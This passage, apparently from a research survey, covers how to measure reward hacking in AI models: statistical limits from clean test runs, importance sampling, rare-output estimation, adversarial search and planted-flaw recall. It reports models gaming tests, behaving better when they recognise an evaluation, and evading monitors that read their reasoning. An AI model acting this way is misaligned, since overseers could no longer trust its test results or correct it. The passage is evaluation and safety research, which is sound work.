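Two further experiments link this knowledge to behaviour. In the first, the researchers found directions in the model's activations corresponding to the three abilities. Removing them lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy on a separate measure fell only from 61 to 59 percent. Ordinary failures also increased, so the researchers don't present the removal as a fix without side effects. In the second, they asked each saved version of the model questions about misaligned behaviour unrelated to coding. Versions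 with more knowledge of the hacks gave more misaligned answers, and the knowledge rose about 45 steps before the misalignment did. Both grew during training, so the order is suggestive but doesn't prove that one caused the other.

A tester who doesn't know which loopholes a proxy has can't write the same questions, although a scan like BenchJack's could supply candidates.

### When a test differs from real work

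A planted exploit may be easier to find than a natural one, or a model may respond to it differently. Roth and colleagues could set how hard a planted solution was to reach, from a file whose location was given to the model to an encrypted file with its key in another folder. Models hacked less when the exploit was harder to reach, so the measured rate depends partly on how the tester hides it. A model might also treat an unguarded answer file as part of the task, and open it more readily than it would open a colleague's private notes.

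Shortcuts that arise from the task itself are closer to real work than planted ones. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 models used such shortcuts at rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. These rates are mostly lower than those in the games, but the models and definitions also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much planting a shortcut affects the rate. Measuring that effect would require giving the same models a planted and a natural version of the same shortcut.

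A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, reports that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding and another, that the newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes equal scores as a sign that alignment has worsened.

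GPT-6.2 Astra is also the model with the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test. The system card doesn't establish that it recognised Gray Swan's scenarios, but simple arithmetic shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of tests and never cheats on those, while it cheats at a rate $q$ whenever it believes the work is real. The measured rate is then

$$(1-a)\,q.$$

A measured rate of 0.8 percent corresponds to 8 percent in real work if $a$ is 0.9, and to 1.6 percent if $a$ is 0.5.

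Testers cannot observe $a$ directly. They can look for remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and Mowshowitz says that GPT-6 Astra already did this. Testers can also run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as an artificial file name or a stated score, and once with those signs replaced by details from real projects. If the model cheats more in the realistic version, the ordinary test underestimates its cheating. If the rates match, the signs may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

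Developers can avoid the artificial setting by using records of real work. They can run a detector over the records and have people check a sample of what it flags. The detector will be less reliable than a program that watches a single file, because it has to find hacks that nobody planted, in tasks that often have no answer key.

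## What a search that finds nothing shows

If a detector flags nothing in a month of an agent's real work, and that work is a random sample of how people will use the agent, the result puts an upper limit on how often the agent fails. When an attacker spends a month on a reward model and finds no exploit, the result gives no such limit, because nobody knows how likely the attack was to find an exploit if one existed.

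### Clean random samples

Suppose a system games its objective on a share $p$ of tasks. The chance that $n$ independent trials are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the usual upper limit on $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. After 3,000 clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. A system at that limit would still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. The confidence level describes the method: if the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

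If the judge catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent, because a system that fails on 0.2 percent of tasks would produce detected failures on only 0.1 percent. In general the limit is $3/(nr)$, where $r$ is the share of failures the judge catches.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If a tester runs each of 100 tasks 30 times, and the result depends mostly on the task, the evidence is closer to 100 trials than to 3,000, and the limit is about 3 percent.
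- The tasks come from the same distribution as real use.
- The system behaves the same way in the test as in use, which may not hold if it recognises the test.
- Nobody has adjusted the system to pass these particular tasks. After a repair, the tester needs fresh ones.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how the choice of unit changes the upper limit on an error rate. Its evaluation procedure made no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent on the false admission rate. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gives 54 clean results and a limit of 5.4 percent, but the paper treats that count as descriptive only and bases its safety claim on the 20 components. It makes no claim about kinds of component it didn't test.

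A change in the mix of tasks can invalidate the bound even if the system stays the same. Suppose 1 percent of the tested tasks let an agent edit its own tests. A sample of 3,000 includes about 30 of these, so finding no failures only rules out a failure rate above about 10 percent on them. If half of a new customer's tasks are of this kind, the agent could fail on 5 percent of that customer's tasks, which is 50 times the original bound of 0.1 percent.

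A clean result can also be too weak to distinguish a better system from a worse one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses about a model's failure rate, one putting it twice as high as the other. For someone who initially thinks the two equally likely, a clean result on a 520-prompt benchmark lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 7 percent if the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, but only to about 43 percent if they are 0.1 and 0.05 percent. Even with 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as a practical maximum, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

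### Importance sampling

Rare failures can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance may occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model. Ruling out that rate by random testing would take about three million trials without a failure.

Importance sampling needs fewer trials because the tester deliberately includes more of the situations where failure is likely, then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in real use and $q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the test, the estimated failure rate is

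$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i),$$

where $c(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose one coding task in 10,000 has a test that contradicts its instructions, and an agent cheats on 5 percent of those tasks. The overall rate is five in a million, so a random test would need 200,000 tasks, on average, to show one case. A tester instead builds 2,000 tasks, half of them with contradictory tests, and sees the agent cheat on 50. These tasks are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each case counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is

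$$\frac{50}{5{,}000 \times 2{,}000} = 0.000005,$$

which is the correct rate.

Now suppose the agent also cheats on one ordinary task in 2,000 for an unrelated reason. There is about a 60 percent chance that the 1,000 ordinary tasks in the test include no such case. The tester would then report about five in a million, although the true rate would be about 505 in a million. If one case did turn up, the estimate would rise to about 1,000 in a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage, which occurs when a test rarely samples a kind of failure that accounts for a substantial share of the real risk.

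### Learning where agents fail

To use importance sampling, a tester needs to know roughly where the failures are. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict this for two simulated agents. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The final humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for the network to learn from, so the researchers trained the network on earlier versions of the agents, which had failed more often.

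To find one failure quickly, they drew many starting conditions and ran the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they had to sample more widely so that the test would include every kind of failure. If $f(x)$ is the chance of failure from starting condition $x$, the best sampling probability is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$.

| Measure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
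| Reduction in episodes needed to find a failure | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Random trials needed to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Trials needed with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the number of trials needed for a 95 percent chance of estimating the true rate to within a factor of three. Random testing was also poor at choosing between agents. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 humanoid agents had never failed, so the tests couldn't rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked an agent more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

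The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the predictor underestimates the risk of failure in some region, the estimate of the overall failure rate will often be too low. This is a particular concern for specification gaming because some exploits, such as the stopped car in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, appear only in more capable agents. A predictor trained on smaller networks would have had no examples of that exploit.

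### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, looking for near mid-air collisions. A reinforcement learning agent chooses disturbances in the simulated environment at each step. The simulator returns the probability of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. Among sequences that end in failure, the agent tries to maximise

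$$\sum_t \log p(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$. If the disturbances are independent, this selects the most probable sequence. Lee's approach can also look for failures that occur in one system but not another, which would help a tester check whether a repair had introduced new ones.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) showed that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently. But Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that an agent rewarded for likely disturbances may choose only ordinary ones and never reach a failure, which means the search tool can game its own proxy. They avoided this with Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance. It found failures in pedestrian-crossing scenarios where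 other methods couldn't.

Even when a search finds a failure, the probability of that sequence is only a lower limit on the failure rate. Many other sequences may also end in failure, so the search gives no upper limit. The probabilities come from the simulator, so they are only as accurate as its model of the world.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether researchers can estimate an event's probability without seeing the event in ordinary sampling. They used three small language models with one to four layers, and chose tokens whose probability of being the model's top choice for the next token was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

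Their importance sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely. One adapted greedy coordinate gradient search, the token-swapping method that Christian and colleagues used on reward models. Another approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding an input that produces the token. The best version split the model's activations on ordinary inputs into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

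Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails whenever the triggering input is too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a seemingly random code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

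The comparison somewhat favored methods that often returned zero, because Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a measure of error that can handle zeros. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling estimates were frequently zero because the search found no triggering input. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

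Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a one-in-a-million chance can be split into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, then copies and varies them. Its estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation, but their errors varied more from token to token. Extrapolation scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety tester might want to.

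These experiments concern single tokens, whereas gaming usually takes a whole answer or a long series of actions. More recent methods estimate the probability of complete replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes changing a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then correcting for the change. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of its samples to the partial replies that look most informative. Both methods require the tester to specify which event to look for, so their estimates don't cover kinds of gaming that nobody has described.

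### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A pass on a single attempt doesn't show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then used the ten highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more queries.

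If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ fitted to the ten highest values. Suppose $Q$ is 0.01 percent at 100 queries and 0.1 percent at 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, and it should fall by the same factor of 0.75 with every further tenfold increase.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
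|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5% (forecast) |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but the trend would still be a warning sign.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this test, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

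With only ten values, a forecast depends heavily on which queries are in the test. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and they didn't study what happens when the kinds of query change. In most of their experiments, they could read the probability of a particular reply directly from the model. For an agent, a tester would have to estimate the probability by repeating each long task many times. An exploit that depends on a feature missing from every test task would also not affect the trend.

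### Why a clean attack gives no bound

An attacker chooses each attempt because it might work, so 3,000 failed attacks are not a random sample of 3,000 uses. The system might fail often on ordinary tasks that the attacker never tried. Jones and colleagues note that optimised searches may find failures too rare to occur in practice and may miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Tiwari and colleagues' gradient search, for example, missed the exploit that a trained policy later found in the same Qwen reward model. The number of tests needed to rule out every exploit also grows exponentially with the number of settings.

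A clean attack can still be good evidence if the attack would probably have found an exploit. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the search reports an exploit when the system has one, and $q_0$ the chance that it reports one when the system doesn't. A clean result then multiplies the odds that an exploit exists by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an exploit. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a clean search lowers this estimate to 10 percent. With $q_1 = 0.2$ and $q_0 = 0$, the estimate falls only to 44 percent. If both are 0.9, as might happen with a judge that flags almost everything, a clean search provides no evidence. A high success rate against known bad systems is therefore not enough, and the tester should also try the attack on systems believed to be sound.

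### Recall on planted flaws

The direct way to estimate $q_1$ is to plant flaws and see how many the search finds. Someone who isn't running the search adds the flaws to copies of the proxy or the task, and the searchers use the same methods and budget as in the real test. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes security teams doing this with injected software flaws, and Wang and colleagues planted biases to check their search for flaws in reward models.

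The estimate is rough when few flaws are planted. If a search finds 18 of 20, its measured recall is 90 percent, but at 95 percent confidence its true recall could be as low as 72 percent. Even a search that finds all 20 could miss up to 13.9 percent of such flaws at that confidence level, the same bound as for 20 clean trials.

The number of flaws planted together can also distort the result. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find vulnerabilities in computer programs. Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of them in C files with one vulnerability, but only 39 percent in files with nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. A tester who planted nine flaws at once could therefore underestimate how well the search finds a single flaw. Planting them one at a time could lead the tester to overestimate the share of flaws the search would find in a system that has many.

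A more basic problem is that people plant the flaws they think of. If these are all editable test files and hard-coded answers, high recall is little evidence that the search would find subtler exploits, such as flattery that the judge also scores highly. The tester should therefore report recall separately for each kind of flaw, and include flaws copied from past incidents that the searchers haven't seen.

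### Overlap between independent teams

When searches do find exploits, two independent teams can estimate how many remain from the overlap between their lists, as with METR's two filters. Suppose one team finds 20 exploits, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's exploits, so it probably found about half of all exploits, which puts the total at

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

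Together the teams found 25 different exploits, so about five remain.

Teams with similar tools tend to find the same easy exploits and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 20 easy exploits, each of which a team finds 90 percent of the time, and 20 hard ones, each of which it finds 10 percent of the time. On average, each team finds 20, with about 16.4 in common. The formula gives a total of about 24, so the teams would conclude that they had missed at most one exploit when they had missed about 16. Giving the teams different kinds of access, such as scores for one and gradients for the other, should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

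If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the tester can't use overlap to judge the search and has to rely on planted flaws.

How often users will meet unfound exploits also matters more than how many there are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates this frequency from a random sample of use, by dividing the number of defects seen exactly once by the sample size. If 10,000 records of real work contain 12 kinds of exploit, four of which appear only once, the chance that the next task involves an unseen kind is about 0.04 percent. On average this estimate is at least as high as the true chance, but it can be too low in a particular sample. The paper therefore recommends testing until an upper confidence limit, not just the estimate, is acceptably low.

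### Must finite oversight miss something?

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect gaps. It models a person and an AI system that begin with different beliefs about which of $D$ possible states a task is in. They exchange messages until, with high probability, they nearly agree on the expected value of the person's objective. The number of messages Nayebi's method needs grows in proportion to $D$ if computing power is unlimited, but when it is limited, the bound on the method's running time grows exponentially with $D$. For a task with 40 yes-or-no features, $D$ is about a trillion.

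The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that with large task spaces and finite samples, "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Finite oversight covers rare, high-loss states too thinly, so Nayebi recommends concentrating it on safety-critical parts of the task space instead of spreading it evenly.

The point about sampling is sound. If the bad states have a combined probability of one in 10 million, a million random cases have only about a 10 percent chance of including one, while a billion uses would include about 100. But these numbers depend on the probability of the bad states, not on $D$. A million clean random trials limit the failure rate to about three in a million whether the task has a thousand states or a trillion. A large task space prevents a tester from checking every state, but the tester can show that failures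 are rare without doing so.

Gaps in coverage alone do not show that hacking is inevitable. A system may behave well in a state that nobody checked, and it may not have been optimised hard enough to find an exploit there. Wang and Huang provide part of the missing argument by adapting the economic argument that workers paid for measurable tasks neglect those that are hard to measure. But their result concerns qualities the evaluation leaves out, not rare states it misses.

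Nayebi also derives the bounds without assuming anything about the task's structure, and acknowledges that agreement becomes much easier when the agents' beliefs have a simple structure, for example when the features are independent. Structure helps testing too, since a covering array can expose a fault that depends on only a few features.

Finally, the exponential bound describes what one method might need and doesn't prove that every method needs as much. In Nayebi's example, the bound for agents with limited computing power is about $10^{26\text{ billion}}$ operations, even though there is only one possible state and so nothing to disagree about. Nayebi also proves a separate lower bound, but it concerns the number of objectives and agents, and it makes agreement infeasible when there are exponentially many of either.

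Nayebi argues that assuming cooperative, rational agents makes these results more worrying, since uncooperative ones would be harder to align. That is reasonable for the lower bound, but the exponential upper bound is weaker evidence because a designer doesn't have to use this method or reach agreement about every state.

The practical advice is better supported than the claim of inevitability. If 0.1 percent of tasks could lead to serious harm, 3,000 random trials would include only about three of them. If all 3,000 trials used such tasks and found no failures, that would suggest a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent among them, or at most one dangerous failure per million tasks overall. This estimate depends on identifying the dangerous tasks correctly.

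### What a test report should state

Published results often omit information needed for these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader can't put these counts into the $3/n$ formula as if they were independent trials. A bare "0%" is even less informative, since it could mean no failures in 20 trials or four in 1,000, rounded down.

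The table lists what a report should include, with invented entries for a test of a coding agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Passing the visible tests without solving the task |
| System | Model version, instructions, tools and time limit |
| Source of the trials | 3,000 different tasks, drawn at random from last month's use, one run each |
| Result, as a count | 0 of 3,000 |
| Reference judgement | New tests and a judge model, which together caught 45 of 50 known cases |
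| Upper limit | 0.11%, at 95% confidence, if the judge catches 90% of cases |
| Adversarial search | Two attackers, with their access, computing time and number of attempts |
| Recall on planted flaws | 9 of 10 editable tests, 3 of 10 misleading explanations |
| Repairs | Two exploits fixed, followed by a new sample of tasks |
| Not covered | Tasks longer than two hours, and languages other than Python |

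The upper limit applies only to tasks like those in the sample, and the planted flaws show only how well the search finds flaws of those kinds. A report should keep the two results separate, since a reader can't combine them into a single probability that the system is safe. In this example, the search missed seven of ten misleading explanations, so finding none in the real system is weak evidence that it doesn't produce them.
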